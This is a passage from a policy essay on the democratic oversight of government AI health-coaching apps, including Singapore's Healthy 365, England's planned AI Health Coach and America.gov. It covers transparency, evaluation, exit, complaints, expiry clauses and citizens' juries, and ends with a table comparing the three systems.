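Publication could also help people cheat. Someone who knows how the app detects faked steps can fake them better, so the ministry may reasonably keep its fraud checks secret. Suppliers will claim trade secrecy, but they can disclose that the app ranks messages by how likely a user is to open them without revealing any code. A conversational coach has no fixed library of messages to publish, so the ministry running it should publish the coach's instructions, approved health claims and safety test results.

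Democratic oversight would require evaluators to register their main outcome in advance. A ministry under pressure can measure ten outcomes and announce whichever improved, and registration makes this easy to spot. In Wolverhampton, the evaluators had specified their analysis in advance, so readers could tell it from the more favourable one.

Cost is a weaker objection than it looks, because an app can evaluate itself cheaply by not messaging a random few of its users. Suppose Singapore withheld messages from 5 per cent of NudgeRank's 1.1 million users, or 55,000 people. The 2023 trial's 82 steps were about 0.02 standard deviations, so the standard deviation was roughly 4,100 steps. The margin of error (95 per cent) for the difference between the groups would be:

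1.96 × 4,100 × √(1/55,000 + 1/1,045,000) ≈ 35 steps

An effect of 82 steps would show up clearly if the Board also reported how often each group uploaded its data. The 55,000 people would miss some messages, but nobody yet knows whether they would be worse off without them.

Having scientists approve the factual claims in the government's AI messages gives unelected people control over part of each message, and their review takes time. Ministers would still choose the goals. Staff could reuse an approved claim in many messages, so only new claims would need review.

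The app shouldn't make leaving difficult, even though the people who leave may be those who most need help, and some will leave in a bad week and regret it. It can offer them a pause. A ministry could technically meet this requirement but bury the exit button four menus deep, so evaluators should time how long ordinary users take to find it.

Disputes about missing vouchers could overwhelm an outside reviewer, so a helpdesk can handle those and pass on complaints about safety or unfair pressure. The reviewer is most useful for spotting patterns. One complaint about a reminder sent at 1 p.m. seems trivial, but 3,000 from night workers would reveal a design fault.

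**Expiry.** Programmes tend to continue because stopping them takes a decision. An expiry date in effect nudges the legislature by reversing that default, so that a programme ends unless legislators vote to renew it. But suppliers dislike short contracts, users may lose a service they value, and a busy parliament may renew every programme without reviewing it. A term of four or five years would reduce the disruption. Requiring the evaluation to be published six months before the vote would give critics time to read it and make it harder for the ministry to release only good news at the last minute.

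### What governments already have to do

Britain comes closest to meeting the publication condition. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a common format for public bodies to describe the algorithms they use. According to a UK government policy paper, the standard became mandatory for all departments on 6 February 2024, with exemptions for sensitive information. The government calls it "internationally renowned as best practice" in *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

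In an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray said that algorithmic transparency records cover tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. England's AI Health Coach would interact with the public, so it should need a record. Murray also said that the standard for these records was still being rolled out in phases, two years after it became mandatory. For bodies outside its scope, the standard is only a recommendation, according to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*.

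A record describes a tool, such as the AI the Foreign Office uses to get information more quickly to Britons who need help abroad. A record for a health coach could list the supplier, the data and the purpose without showing what the coach tells people. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that in March 2026 officials analysed how well the records increase public understanding and trust. Understanding is the better test, because an accurate record of a bad system should reduce trust in it.

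In 2011 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee also examined nudging as a whole in its report *Behaviour Change*, using obesity and car use as case studies. The committee concluded that nudges and other non-regulatory measures were less likely to work when governments used them alone, and it criticised the lack of evidence about what changes behaviour across whole populations. It accepted that the government needn't announce a nudge if a perceptive person could discern it, which is close to the standard that Bovens and Schmidt defend.

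The inquiry shows that a committee can question ministers in public, hear from critics and put its doubts on the record. But the government could reject its advice, and the committee was judging a general approach years before software began choosing messages for individuals. A committee that received the evaluation of a particular app before a renewal vote would have far more influence.

Under the EU's AI Act, a public authority must assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights before using them, and it must register their use in an EU database. The Act's high-risk list includes software that decides who is eligible for public healthcare, prioritises emergency patients or prices health insurance.

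Lifestyle coaching isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The rights assessment and the public authority's duty to register therefore wouldn't normally apply to a Greek coach that sent step reminders, though they could if it inferred users' moods from their voices. A coach may also count as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs outside approval, but neither duty applies on that basis. The amendments of 2026 have also postponed the high-risk rules. The Act therefore gives Europeans some protection against a manipulative coach, but little chance to examine an ordinary one before it launches.

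Singapore has a law behind its app. The Health Promotion Board Act 2001 set up the Health Promotion Board, which describes its role as fostering healthy living, providing health education and helping to prevent and detect disease. Parliament therefore authorised a body to promote health, and MPs can question the health minister about it. But "healthy living" could cover almost anything a person does in a day, and the Act, which predates smartphones, sets few limits on how the Board may promote it.

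### What a citizens' jury can add

Opinion polls record what people think before anyone has explained the choice to them. In a citizens' jury, a small, varied group receives time and information before making recommendations.

Stacy Carter and colleagues described an Australian citizens' jury in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (2024). The organisers invited people at random and chose 30 adults who reflected the population in age, gender, ancestry, education and place of residence. The jurors considered when, if ever, the health system should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. They worked online for 15 days, with a handbook and recorded talks from four experts whom they could question, and then met in Sydney for three days.

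The jurors recommended a charter and framework for medical AI under independent governance, along with measures on bias, patients' rights and choices, data, evaluation and public education. Several of these resemble the conditions above, although the jurors were thinking about diagnosis. People might want stricter limits on an app that interrupts their day, or looser ones because a bad step target usually matters less than a missed cancer.

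In a study published in 2021 by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, two British juries of 18 members each compared AI systems that were more accurate with others that could better explain their decisions. The jurors preferred accuracy in the two healthcare cases, which concerned strokes and kidney transplants, but in recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy.

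The jurors accepted less explanation in return for better medical decisions, so a ministry would be wrong to cite their view as permission to run an unexplained health app. NudgeRank's published tests measured how well it predicted opens and ratings, so they don't show that users get a comparable benefit.

Whoever writes a jury's question and picks its experts can influence the answer, and 30 people can't authorise a programme for millions. Abiri would give this kind of deliberation more weight by having citizens' assemblies, hearings and online consultations help to write the principles that AI models must follow. For a lifestyle app, it would be enough to give a jury the smaller role of recommending which behaviours the law should list, and parliament would have to give reasons for any it changed.

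Random selection can also miss the people most at risk. Andrić and Kasirzadeh describe a Police Scotland anti-violence campaign that began by interviewing people from the targeted areas who had escaped violence. The interviewees also checked whether the resulting film was realistic. Almost 500 of the people targeted asked for help within three months. There was no comparison group, so some might have asked anyway, but the interviews gave the police knowledge that a representative sample might not have had. A ministry designing a coach should similarly talk to night workers and people who have recovered from eating disorders.

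### Three systems against the list

The comparison below includes America.gov because people ask it about their health, although it isn't a lifestyle coach. Many of the entries for England's coach are unknown because it is still in development.

| Condition | Healthy 365 | England's AI Health Coach | America.gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law naming behaviours | Unmet: the 2001 Act covers health promotion in general | Unmet so far: the coach is a commitment in a government plan | Unmet: launched by the White House |
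| Messages and software's target published | Partly met: papers describe the ranking and quote some messages | Unknown: a transparency record should be due | Unmet: instructions not published |
| Independent, registered evaluation | Unmet in the 2023 trial: the supplier's staff did the analysis | Unknown | Unknown |
| Scientific control of content | Partly met: the Board's experts write the messages | Unknown | Unmet: political appointees have changed a source page |
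| Easy exit | Partly met: users can close the account in the app, but must email to leave some programmes | Unknown | Met: people use it only when they choose to |
| Outside complaints | Partly met: mediation and the courts | Partly met: the ombudsman covers departments and the NHS | Unknown |
| Expiry date | Unmet: the terms set no end date | Unknown | Unknown |

Counting the conditions each system meets is a poor way to judge which is best. America.gov does well on the exit condition because it sends no prompts, but that doesn't help a parent who gets a false answer about vaccines. Its changing answers on politics also show why publishing instructions matters more for a chatbot than for a fixed set of messages.

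The Board could improve Healthy 365 quickly, and at almost no cost, by publishing the message library it already has. The complaints process needs more work. Under the terms, the Board's decision on all matters relating to the app is "final and binding", and it needn't give reasons for its decisions on awards. Singapore's courts may not treat the Board's decisions as final, but the clause, like the Board's liability terms, could discourage complaints.

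England has the best opportunity to add these conditions, because adding them is easier before launch than afterwards. DHSC could strengthen the tests it has already promised by registering them, naming an outside evaluator and saying in advance what result would make it stop.

### When the government doesn't expect to lose

A renewal vote restrains a ministry only if the legislature might vote no. In Singapore, the People's Action Party has governed since 1959 and won 87 of the 97 elected seats in 2025. Saudi Arabia has no elected national parliament, and the king appoints the council that advises on laws.

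Singaporeans vote regularly, opposition MPs can question ministers, and public criticism sometimes works. Within weeks of the outcry over police access to TraceTogether data, the government passed a law limiting that access, although it was in no danger of losing power. But the government also decided how much to concede, and voters had no realistic chance of replacing it with a party that would restore the original promise to use the data only for contact tracing.

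Defenders of Singapore's government could reply that people keep electing it because it governs well, and that a health app run by a competent, popular government needs less checking. A competent government will probably send sensible messages, but its competence doesn't give citizens a way to stop bad ones. Lazar argues that even a benevolent ruler who follows good procedures lacks the authority to govern without democratic authorisation. Singapore's elections give its government a stronger claim to authority than such a ruler has, but a weaker one than it would have if the opposition had a fair chance of winning.

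Saudi Arabia can't meet any of the democratic conditions without changing its political system. A vote by an appointed council would be one part of the state approving another. Campaign groups can't provide this oversight either, because Saudi courts have imprisoned people for criticising the government on social media. Someone who thinks the coach gives bad advice may sensibly keep quiet.

Democratic oversight requires regulators, courts and reporters as well as competitive elections, and Schmidt's theory depends on all of these. American elections are fiercely competitive, yet the White House could launch America.gov by its own decision, and the site's operators can change the system's instructions in minutes. People who vote every four years can't supervise a system that changes every day, so they need those institutions to do it between elections.

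Governments without real political competition can still meet several conditions by publishing their messages, paying foreign researchers to test the app, deleting data on request and letting users leave with one tap. These measures would make users safer, but they wouldn't give citizens a say in what the programme is for, and the government could withdraw them at any time.

If citizens can't control a government AI programme collectively, it matters more that each person can control their own use of it. An AI coach can give users this control by waiting for them to open it, working towards goals they chose, and deleting their data when they leave. A government should enrol people automatically or send them unprompted messages only if it has a public mandate to do so.
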